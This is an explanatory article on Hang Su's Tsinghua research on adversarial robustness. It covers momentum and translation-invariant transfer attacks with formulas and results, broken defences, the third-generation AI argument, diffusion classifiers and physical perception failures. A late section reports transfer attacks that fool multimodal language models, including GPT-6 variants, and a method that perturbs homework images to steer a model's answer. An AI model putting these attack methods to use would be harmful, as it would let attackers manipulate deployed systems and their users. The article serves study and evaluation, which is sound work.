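# Su Hang's research on robust and trustworthy AI at Tsinghua University

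## From crowd video to attacks on image classifiers, 2014–2019

Su Hang (苏航), who publishes as Hang Su, is an associate professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Much of his research is on robustness, meaning whether an AI system keeps giving the right answer when somebody tries to make it fail. He does it largely within TSAIL, Tsinghua professor Zhu Jun's machine learning group. The group began with photographs altered to fool image classifiers, and later turned to vehicles, robots, language models that take in images, and AI agents.

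### Career and publication record

Su's Tsinghua faculty page lists three degrees in electronic engineering from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the last of them a doctorate in 2014. His early research was on crowd video and microscope images of cells. A 2012 paper that treated a crowd's movement as the flow of a viscous fluid won a best paper award at AVSS, a surveillance conference. His cell research, mostly with Zhaozheng Yin, Seungil Huh and Takeo Kanade, won him a Young Investigator Award from the medical imaging conference MICCAI the same year.

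The computer science bibliography dblp dates Su's first papers with Zhu, and with the student Yinpeng Dong, to 2016. These were still about crowds, cells and learning from partly labelled data. In 2017 the three turned to interpretability, the study of why a neural network gives a particular answer. Altered images first appear in the titles of Su's papers in this work, as a tool for examining the inside of networks. The first of the attacks described below followed within months.

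Su's papers are hard to count because dblp distinguishes eleven numbered researchers called Hang Su. The Tsinghua researcher's entry, dblp's *Hang Su 0006*, listed 67 journal articles, 137 conference papers and 166 preprints in April 2026. Many of the preprints are earlier versions of the conference papers, so adding the three figures would count some work twice. The entry may also include other people's papers, as a few on tracking ships by marine radar look out of place. It probably omits some of his own papers too. The page for unassigned papers, dblp's *Hang Su*, includes two from 2024 on fooling vision systems with printed patterns, and one of their authors, Huanqian Yan, is also a co-author on the 0006 list. According to a speaker biography from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU's *Hang Su*, he has "over 100 papers" and more than 11,000 citations, and chairs a standards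 group on generative models.

Nearly all of these papers have several authors. On the two most important attack papers up to 2019, Dong is the first author, Zhu is the corresponding author, and Su is listed between them, so Su shares credit for the results with the other authors.

### Adversarial examples and transferability

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the colour values of a picture and returns a label, such as a dog breed. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. People often cannot see the change.

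Researchers keep the change small by setting a perturbation budget, written ε. In the work described here, ε limits every colour value separately. Digital images store colour on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 lets an attacker make any value brighter or darker by at most 16 steps, about 6% of the range. Given an original image x with true label y, the attacker looks for an image x* that the classifier f mislabels, so that f(x*) ≠ y, while staying within the budget, ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε. This is a non-targeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder.

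How the attacker searches depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each colour value and how strongly the model's error would respond. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. Some black-box attackers can send the model queries and see its answers. Others have no contact with the model before the attack and rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. They download or train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and then try the resulting image on the target.

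Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained on similar data learn similar boundaries between categories. These boundaries are not identical, but the momentum attack exploits what the models have in common.

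### The momentum attack

In 2017 attackers had two standard gradient methods, each with its own weakness. The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so every colour value moves by the whole budget. This works if the loss keeps rising linearly over that distance. Often it does not, and the attack fails even against the model used to compute it.

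The iterative version divides the perturbation budget ε into T steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each. It fools the source model nearly every time, but its adversarial examples transfer less well to other models than those from the single-step version, because they overfit to the source model.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, gave the iterative attack a memory. Su is the fourth of the paper's seven authors, and it appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. Starting from g₀ = 0, each round of the attack goes as follows:

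1. Compute the gradient ∇J(xₜ, y) at the current image xₜ.
2. Divide it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. Gradients differ a good deal in scale from one round to the next, and this puts them on an equal footing.
3. Add the result to the accumulated direction: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁.
4. Move the image by one signed step: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

The decay factor μ controls how much weight the attack gives to past gradients. At μ = 0 the attack reduces to the plain iterative method, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Black-box success in the experiments peaked near μ = 1.

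For example, with μ = 1, a single colour value might have normalised gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.3 over three rounds. Real gradients are far smaller, since a typical input has some 268,000 colour values and the sizes of their normalised gradients must sum to 1, but only signs and proportions matter here. With ε = 16 and ten rounds, each step moves the colour value by 1.6.

| Round | Normalised gradient | Plain iterative step | Accumulated g | Momentum step |
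|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +1.6 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.6 | 0.1 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +1.6 | 0.4 | +1.6 |

The plain attack reverses in round 2 and then reverses again, ending 1.6 above where it began. The momentum attack treats the −0.3 as a brief objection, keeps going, and ends 4.8 above. (In practice the two images would differ after round 2 and so would their gradients. The example holds the gradients fixed for comparison.)

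There are two possible explanations for why a steadier direction fools other models more often. The first is that an attack following each new gradient easily gets stuck in a small region around the picture where one network errs but others do not. Averaging gradients over several rounds cancels some of the local variation and leaves the broader slope, which other models are more likely to share. To check the first part of this explanation, Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive steps and found that the momentum attack's direction was more stable. They also suggested that steps that do not cancel produce a larger total change within the same budget, which may itself improve transfer. The worked example shows both effects at once (4.8 against 1.6), and the angle measurements cannot separate them.

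The gain itself is plain enough. The tests used 1,000 images that every model classified correctly beforehand, a budget of 16 and ten rounds. When the attackers used the network Inception v3 as the source, the share of altered images that each model mislabelled was:

| Model under attack | Single step | Plain iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
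| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

The last row is the exception, as momentum alone did little against ensemble adversarial training. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Florian Tramèr and colleagues strengthened it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) by adding examples made on other models, so that the defended model learns to resist images that transfer.

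The attack worked better when it used several source models at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the models' logits, the raw scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities, and ran the momentum attack on the average. Images made this way on three ordinary networks fooled a fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the plain iterative attack. The rate reached 23% to 40% against models with ensemble adversarial training, but the six source models in those tests included two others trained the same way, so the attack was developed partly on models similar to its target.

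### The 2017 competition

The method was then tested against other teams' entries in a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference (now NeurIPS). Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran the contest, which had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images, with budgets between 4 and 16. TSAIL came first in all three tracks.

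TSAIL's non-targeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, and its targeted attack 40.2%. The runner-up in the non-targeted track averaged 77.7%, but its lowest success rate against any defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for TSAIL's attack. Kurakin and colleagues do not list Su among the six team members, but he is an author of the paper that describes the winning method.

Cihang Xie and colleagues soon improved on the winning momentum attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) by randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation. Their attack had an average success rate of 73.0% against the contest's top defences and official baselines, compared with 66.4% for the momentum attack.

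TSAIL's winning defence was a denoiser, a second network that tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. The team described it in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). They trained it to make the classifier's internal representation of the cleaned picture match that of the original, rather than to restore the original pixels. The defended system correctly classified 95.3% of the contest's adversarial images on average, and 11.8% under the attack that lowered its accuracy most.

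### The translation-invariant attack

The contest left open whether several defences were safe from an attacker with no access to the model. They seemed to withstand transferred images, even though researchers could break many such defences in the white-box setting.

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (CVPR 2019), Dong, Pang and colleagues, with Su as third author, first examined which parts of a picture each model relied on. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, but defended networks relied on different ones, because of their training data or because they altered the picture before classifying it. An adversarial image made on an ordinary network is closely fitted to the regions that network uses, so it is less effective against a model that relies on other regions.

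Their remedy was to make the perturbation work on many slightly shifted copies of the picture at once, so that it could not depend on exact positions. Done directly this is expensive. With shifts of up to k pixels in each direction there are (2k + 1)² copies, which for k = 7 means 225 gradients per step. But a convolutional network, the kind used here, responds almost identically to a picture and to the same picture moved by a few pixels. The authors confirmed on four networks that the loss changed smoothly for shifts of up to 10 pixels. If the gradient at a shifted copy is nearly the gradient at the original, one can compute it once, shift the result 225 ways and take a weighted average. That is the same as convolving the gradient with a fixed grid of weights W, or in plainer terms, blurring it:

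x* = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x, y))

The weights follow a bell curve that peaks at the centre of the grid. Success against defended models rose with the size of the grid and levelled off at about 15 × 15. Because the blur changes only the gradient, it can be added to other attacks. In the momentum attack, it comes before the normalisation.

The experiments used eight defences, a budget of 16 and 1,000 images from the contest. The attackers made the adversarial images on four ordinary, undefended networks. This was a fairer test of attacking without knowledge of the target than the earlier one, which used closely related source models. Averaged over the eight defences, blurring raised the momentum attack's success rate from 46% to 73%, and adding Xie's random resizing raised it to 82%.

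Blurring helped much more against some defences than others. It raised the full attack's success rate from 57.7% to 82.6% against TSAIL's own denoiser, but only from 82.5% to 83.4% against a defence that compressed the picture as a JPEG, because the unblurred attack already worked well there. This fits fairly well with the authors' explanation that blurring helps when a defence has shifted the model's attention, and adds little when attacks already transfer well.

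The tests showed convincingly that defences which had looked strong against transferred images failed against attackers who knew nothing about them, which was bad news for the field. Dong and colleagues went further and concluded that such defences "cannot be deployed in real-world applications", but eight defences tested at one fairly generous budget cannot establish that. There had already been signs of this weakness in the contest, where the best defences averaged over 90% accuracy but no entry stayed above 53.6% against every attack. A defence's average accuracy against known attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against the next one. In 2020, Su and two colleagues used the momentum attack as evidence in their argument for a "third-generation AI".

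### Transfer attacks in evaluation, 2025–2026

Transfer attacks have since become a routine way to test models whose parameters are secret, including most leading commercial systems today. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) distinguishes transfer between model designs, between tasks and between training datasets, and measures each by how often the attack succeeds on the new model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that the field still had no standard benchmark for transfer attacks, and proposes one.

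Researchers have kept much of the 2017 set-up. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) takes its 1,000 source images from the contest's development set and tries them on 15 multimodal models, which are language models that also take images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests a defence on 100 of the contest images, still with a budget of 16. It uses an attack on five vision models taken from MultiTrust, a benchmark Su co-wrote.

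The targets are far more capable than Inception v3 but still vulnerable. In results added to *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), transferred images succeeded 53% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, across 1,000 image pairs with a perturbation budget of 16. No earlier attack in the comparison exceeded 36% on either model.

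Such figures depend heavily on the attack and on what counts as success. Under a strict criterion, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a success rate of 17.7% on the older GPT-5.4 for its own method and 2.1% for an earlier one. Tested with only the earlier attack, the model would have looked nearly immune. Although a successful transfer attack proves a weakness, failure may only mean that the attacker picked the wrong method or substitute models.

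*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) uses the same technique defensively. It adds perturbations to the images in students' exercises so that a multimodal model asked to do the homework gives a response the teacher's side has chosen. It computes the perturbations by attacking six open models together over 50 steps, with a budget of 16 and μ = 1.

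## The case for third-generation AI and the defences tested since, 2020–2024

By 2020 the group had repeatedly shown that image classifiers are easy to fool. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (2020) argued that deep learning is fragile because it fits patterns without understanding them, and that the solution is to combine it with symbolic knowledge. Zhang, the corresponding author, was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, followed in 2023.

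### The security argument

In the paper's scheme, first-generation AI is built on symbols and rules. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that drew on 700,000 master games and beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People can follow such a system's reasoning, but they have to supply most of its knowledge by hand, and the methods only work on well-structured problems. The second generation is deep learning, which gets its abilities from data, and the third would combine the two approaches.

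Their case against deep learning rests on two examples from the group's own work. In the first, the network Inception v3 correctly classifies a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After ten steps of the momentum attack, it labels a nearly identical picture a dog with 99.99% confidence. The second example is a neuron in the network VGG-16 that responds most strongly to one small part of a bird's head, which the network relies on to recognise birds. Adversarial images of people, beer bottles and horses also activate the neuron, and the network classifies them as birds.

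To explain these failures, the authors go back to learning theory. Training picks, from a family of functions, the one with the lowest average error on the data:

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ measures the error on one example and E is the average. With more data, f* approaches the true function if the choice of network and error measure doesn't depend on the data, the number of examples is huge, and the examples are complete and free of noise. Real data are incomplete and noisy, so the guarantee fails. The paper adds that networks pick up recurring fragments, like the piece of a bird's head, where a person would see meaningful parts.

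This is a reasonable account of why networks make mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, but it doesn't fully explain adversarial examples. The formula minimises the average error over pictures like those in the data, while an attacker looks for the worst picture near a given one. A network trained on unlimited clean photographs could classify almost all of them correctly and still fail on altered images that no camera would produce. Better data alone would not fix this, but adversarial training might, because it changes what training minimises.

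### Dual-space, single-space and triple-space models

Zhang and colleagues describe two routes to third-generation AI, and then a combination of them.

The dual-space model imitates the brain, with one space for perception, which uses vectors (the lists of numbers that neural networks work with), and another for reasoning, which uses symbols. The system would "raise" raw features into meaningful parts, such as a dog's legs, head and tail, and assemble these into the concept of a dog. Knowledge in the symbolic space would guide this process. The system would learn concepts like eating or sleeping, which pictures alone cannot teach, by acting in an environment and receiving rewards.

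The single-space model represents everything as vectors, which makes better use of computing power. Words become vectors through embedding, which places words with similar meanings close together, and the system processes them alongside features from images and sound. This is still deep learning, so the paper proposes repairing its weaknesses with added knowledge, better defences and Bayesian methods, which keep track of uncertainty.

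The triple-space model links the two. It has one space for raw features, one for vectors that carry some meaning, and one for symbols, and information passes up and down between them. The paper recommends pursuing both routes at once, on the grounds that too little is known about the brain to be certain of the first and nobody can tell how far better algorithms will take the second.

They did not demonstrate a robust system of this kind. The closest things in the article are two early pieces. One is a network whose output neurons learned to respond to the outlines of faces, cars, elephants and birds in training pictures with simple backgrounds. They say it extracts only part of the meaning. The other answers multiple-choice questions about a diagram and a passage of text. They report that systems for this task did only slightly better than random guessing. They report no test of either piece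 under attack.

Symbols could still help in principle. A system with a rule that dogs have legs and a tail might reject the label "dog" for the altered Alps picture because it detects neither. But a network has to detect those parts, and an attacker who can change the picture can attack that network too. If the network detects legs that aren't there, the system will apply its rules correctly to false information. So the proposal needs perception that is already fairly robust, or enough separate checks that an attacker cannot defeat them all at once.

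### The denoiser and the diverse ensemble under adaptive attack

As examples of progress, Zhang and colleagues praise two defences from the group. Su is not an author of either.

The guided denoiser had won the defence track of the 2017 contest, where attackers did not know which defences they would face. Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini tested it with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). They reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% with existing techniques. Because the denoiser is itself a neural network, an attacker can treat it and the classifier as one longer network and compute gradients through both.

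The other defence is an ensemble, a set of networks that classify a picture together. Ordinary ensembles are weak because their members tend to make the same mistakes. Tianyu Pang and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). Their method trains the networks to predict the correct label but divide the remaining probability differently among the wrong ones. Given a picture of a cat, one network might assign most of it to "dog" and another to "truck". It should then be harder for an attacker to alter the picture so that both networks classify it as a dog.

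In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined this ensemble and twelve other published defences. They circumvented all thirteen and concluded that the ensemble was not robust. They had already found it odd that the ensemble reportedly kept 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, at a budget of about 5 on the 0–255 scale. A leading adversarially trained model kept 27.8%, and they thought it fairly unlikely that the ensemble would do better. The original tests had run the main attacks for only ten steps, probably too few to find the worst perturbations.

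They also broke a defence that bears on the idea of separate checks. It gives each category a code of zeros and ones, trains a different network to predict each digit, and chooses the category with the closest code, so an attacker should have to flip many digits at once. The adaptive attack cut the defence's accuracy at a budget of 8 from a reported 57% to under 5%. This shows that redundancy between learned parts can look much safer than it is, although the defence was not a symbolic reasoner of the kind Zhang, Zhu and Su had in mind.

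The 2020 article mentions neither of these evaluations, although both were public before the authors submitted it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that later attacks soon break many defences. They blame this on deep learning, which in their view only fits functions and lacks human understanding. Tramèr and colleagues instead argue that such defences were published because researchers were not making good use of existing tools that could test them properly. The reference list in the English version of the article includes the paper by Tramèr and colleagues.

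### Adversarial training and the 2020 benchmark

The defence that held up best was adversarial training. In its standard form it is a contest between two optimisers, with w standing for the network's parameters:

min over w of E[ max over ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(x̂, y; w) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack. It searches for the altered picture x̂, within the budget ε, with the highest loss L. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on that picture, and the attack starts again on the updated network. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so researchers approximate it with a few gradient steps. With three steps, each update needs about four gradient computations instead of one. If the approximation is poor, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

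Su, Zhu and their colleagues compared this approach with alternatives in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019). They ran 15 attacks against 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacks ranged from white-box methods to ones that use only the model's predicted label. The team adapted the white-box attacks for defences that hide or randomise their gradients.

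The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, first without an attack and then under attack with a perturbation budget of 8. The iterative attack is white-box, while NATTACK uses only the output probabilities returned by queries to the model.

| Model | No attack | Iterative attack | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Diversity-trained ensemble | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
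| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% |

The diverse ensemble has the best accuracy on unaltered pictures but almost none under NATTACK. NATTACK has no access to the model's parameters, yet it did more damage than a white-box attack with full access, which usually means that the gradients were misleading and the white-box attack was too weak. Zhang, Zhu and Su recommend the ensemble and cite this benchmark in the same passage of their 2020 article, but they do not mention adversarial training there, although it was the strongest defence in the benchmark. Pang, who led the work on the ensemble, also co-authored the benchmark.

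The random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network, shows the opposite pattern. It kept 79.7% accuracy against another query attack, NES, probably because its outputs varied too much for the attacker to estimate a gradient. Its accuracy fell to 23.5% against the white-box attack, so testing it only with NES would have greatly overstated its robustness.

A single score can also mislead because the ranking of two models can change with the budget. Under white-box attack, TRADES did better than standard adversarial training at a budget of about 13 but worse at about 38. A budget of 38 allows clearly visible changes, so this reversal matters less in practice than in principle. To show how rankings change, Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the budget. They searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each picture, then counted how many pictures withstood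 the attack at each budget. A second curve showed accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, since a defence that fails after 100 steps takes more effort to break than one that fails after ten.

The benchmark also qualified the group's earlier attack results. Momentum helped adversarial examples transfer on ImageNet but made little difference on CIFAR-10. The authors suggest that the attack without momentum is less prone to overfit its source model when images are small.

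### The later study of image classifiers

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 55 ImageNet models. Su is the corresponding author, and a journal version appeared in 2025. The study covers both attacks and natural robustness, meaning accuracy on pictures that differ from the training data but that nobody has tampered with.

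The team used AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, for its main white-box results. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues had adopted it for their public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), because researchers often overestimated their own defences. At a budget of 4, adversarial training gave the older network ResNet-50 a robust accuracy of 34.1%. Swin-L, a large transformer (a newer type of network that compares all parts of its input), reached 62.3%. The best earlier model the team took from RobustBench reached 49.6%.

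The convolutional network ConvNeXt-L reached 60.1%, so the gain did not depend on transformers. Better training recipes also raised the robust accuracy of the smaller Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6%. Most of the increase came from Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. Starting from a network pre-trained on a larger dataset sped up training but added almost no robustness.

Adversarial training also changed what the networks relied on. They made more use of coarse shapes and less of fine detail. This is some way towards what the 2020 article wanted, and it came from a different training objective without any symbols. But Liu and colleagues found that it usually made networks worse at handling unfamiliar real photographs. ConvNeXt-L, trained normally and adversarially, had the following accuracy:

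| Pictures | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 84.3% | 78.1% |
| Objects with unusual backgrounds and rotations | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| Unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard | 41.3% | 14.1% |
| Objects from deliberately difficult viewpoints | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Sketches | 40.1% | 45.1% |

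The adversarially trained network did better on drawings, which convey objects mostly through shape, and worse on real objects seen from odd angles. So Zhang, Zhu and Su were partly right, since a network can learn to resist small perturbations and still lack anything like a stable concept of a chair. The experiments on the 55 models did not test whether symbols would supply that concept.

### Diffusion classifiers

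Another limitation of adversarial training is that it prepares a network mainly for the kind of attack used in training. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), Huanran Chen and colleagues, including Su and Zhu, instead used a diffusion model as a classifier. Diffusion models normally generate images. During training, the model receives pictures with random noise added, along with a label such as "cat", and learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed.

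If a picture shows a cat, the model should predict the noise better when told "cat" than when told "dog". The classifier adds noise to the picture at many different strengths, tries each label in turn, and averages the squared prediction errors, with suitable weights, into a score D(x, y). The theory of diffusion models relates this score to the probability of the picture given the label, roughly log p(x | y) ≈ −D(x, y) + constant. Bayes' rule turns that into the probability of the label given the picture. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the constant cancels:

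p(y | x) = exp(−D(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(−D(x, k))

Suppose the errors are 10 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 15 for "ship". Subtracting 10 from each leaves the result unchanged, so the three weights are 1, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007. Dividing each by their sum gives about 88% for "cat", 12% for "dog" and under 1% for "ship".

Before classifying, the method also adjusts the picture slightly to make it more probable under the model, which can undo part of an attack. On CIFAR-10 it had a robust accuracy of 75.67% against adaptive attacks with a budget of 8, 4.77 percentage points above the best adversarially trained model at the time. Because it was not trained on any particular attack, it was also more robust to unfamiliar ones.

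The drawback is the amount of computation. With ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, the basic method runs a large network 10,000 times to classify one small picture, while an ordinary classifier runs once. ImageNet's 1,000 labels would require a million runs per picture. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by redesigning the network to predict the noise for all labels in one pass and by sampling the noise levels more efficiently.

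The high score warrants some caution because Tramèr and colleagues had already broken an older classifier that also modelled how pictures arise from labels, cutting its accuracy to below 5%. A follow-up by Chen and colleagues, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), therefore provides a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a given size will change the answer. Their classifier had certified accuracy above 80% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of length 0.25, and above 70% for length 0.5. Length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Shifting all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps out of 255 gives a length of about 1.74, so the guarantee covers much weaker attacks than those used to measure the 75.67% score.

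The diffusion classifier is purely learned, with no symbolic rules, and is among the most robust classifiers the group has produced. That counts against the 2020 article's strong claim that combining the two paradigms is the only way forward. It is more consistent with the article's single-space route, which includes Bayesian methods and image generators as ways to repair deep learning. But if an improved neural network counts as progress towards third-generation AI, almost any successful defence would confirm the theory, and it is hard to say what result could refute it. A fair test would compare systems with and without symbolic knowledge, using similar amounts of computation, under attacks adapted to each.

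### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers that are highly accurate on ordinary images can still fail after tiny changes to their input. Better defences exist, but they reduce accuracy, take more computing time, or both.

Combining knowledge with learning still has official support in China. A national funding call, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), lists poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data as basic problems of deep learning. It offers funding for research into methods that combine rules with learning and do not need large amounts of labelled data. Zhang, Zhu and Su made a similar diagnosis in 2020 and published it again in English in 2023.

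In *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望*, a review of how AI systems withstand and recover from failures, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain that evaluations lack realistic settings. Nearly all the results above come from attackers who edit a digital file directly, but an attacker facing a car or a robot usually has to put something in front of the camera.

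## Robust perception for vehicles, cameras and robots, 2022–2026

From 2022 onwards, Su and his co-authors studied how perception systems fail in physical settings, and built a defence that moves the camera. An attacker in the street has to alter the scene before a camera captures it, and the image changes with the camera's position. Limiting the change to each colour value therefore means little, and the constraints that matter are where the attacker can put something and how large it may be. Many failures need no attacker, since an odd angle, snow or a badly calibrated sensor can be enough to cause them.

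### ViewFool and adversarial viewpoints

In *ViewFool* (2022), Dong, Ruan and colleagues, with Su as third author, searched for viewing angles from which an image classifier fails to recognise an object. People can usually recognise a chair, for example, even from above or behind.

Searching with a real camera would be slow, so they first made a digital copy of each object. They took 100 pictures of it and used them to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the density of any point in space and its colour from any direction. Combining these values along each pixel's line of sight produces a realistic picture from a new position.

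A viewpoint v is then six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position, within limits that keep the object recognisable to people. ViewFool looks for a distribution p(v) of such viewpoints:

max over p(v) of E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p(v))

Here R(v) is the rendered picture, f the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss. H is entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without that term, the search would tend to converge on the single worst viewpoint.

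A single viewpoint would be of little use in the real world, because nobody can hold a camera in exactly the right position. It might also fool the classifier only because of a flaw in the NeRF copy, but such a flaw is much less likely to explain failures across a whole range of angles. The authors also wanted to learn more about where models fail, and they expected a wider search to find viewpoints more likely to fool other models too.

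Computing gradients through the rendering of one 400 × 400 image would take over 300 gigabytes of GPU memory. The researchers instead sampled 50 viewpoints at each of 100 steps and used them to estimate how to shift the viewpoint distribution towards higher loss. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works as a black-box attack.

On 100 computer-made objects, the network ResNet-50 correctly classified 80.7% of ordinary views. Even random viewpoints from the search range fooled it 54% of the time, and ViewFool's viewpoints fooled it 89% of the time. Removing the entropy term by setting λ to zero raised the rate to 92%, but the viewpoints were bunched together and worked less well on the original 3D models. At the centre of the distribution, the success rate on those models was 87% without the entropy term and 91% with it.

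The team then used a phone camera to film eight real objects from around the predicted viewpoints, and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, and labelled one view of a toy-sized school bus a harmonica. It never misclassified the eighth object, an orange, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side.

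The group collected 10,000 rendered pictures from bad viewpoints into a test set, ImageNet-V, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most had scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V, from a large transformer, was 49.85%. Adversarial training did not help much, as the group also found in later tests on unfamiliar photographs. However, the viewpoints came from a search for ResNet-50's failures, and the 100 objects were all synthetic and on white backgrounds. The scores are therefore closer to worst-case accuracy than to a camera's accuracy in normal use.

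One remedy is to train on the bad viewpoints. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that ViewFool was too slow for this, and that its single bell curve could not cover several separate groups of bad angles. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong, Su and colleagues (2023) used a mixture of bell curves instead and reported significant improvements across various classifiers.

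### Weather and sensor faults in driving

A self-driving car needs to know where things are as well as what they are. A 3D object detector draws a box in space around each car, pedestrian or cyclist. Some detectors use cameras, some use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, and some combine the two. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, tested 24 detectors under 27 kinds of simulated trouble, each at five severities. Su and Zhu are the corresponding authors. The corruptions fall into five groups:

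- **Weather (4):** snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.
- **Sensor (10):** camera noise, and missing, noisy or cut-off lidar points.
- **Motion (3):** fast-moving objects, motion blur and errors in motion compensation.
- **Object (8):** unusual shapes and rotations, and damaged lidar points on a single object.
- **Alignment (2):** a camera and lidar that disagree about position or time.

A lidar keeps scanning while the car drives, so it measures the points in one sweep from slightly different positions. Motion compensation corrects for this using an estimate of the car's movement, and the benchmark adds small errors to that estimate.

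The team applied the corruptions to three public driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. The table shows the nuScenes results for the best detector of each type. Scores are mean average precision (maximum 100), which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

| Condition | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
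| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Fast-moving objects | 44.3 | 20.2 | 51.6 |
| Narrowed lidar field of view | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |
| Motion compensation errors | 11.0 | – | 27.6 |
| Average over all applicable corruptions | 49.8 | 22.8 | 61.0 |

On average, the camera detector lost 45% of its score, the lidar detector 16% and the combined one 11%. These averages cover different sets of corruptions, so they are not strictly comparable. They also overstate the robustness of combined systems, because many of the corruptions affect only one sensor. When snow affected both sensors on KITTI, the combined detector Focals Conv fell from 85.9 to 34.8, while the lidar detector PV-RCNN fell from 84.4 to 52.4.

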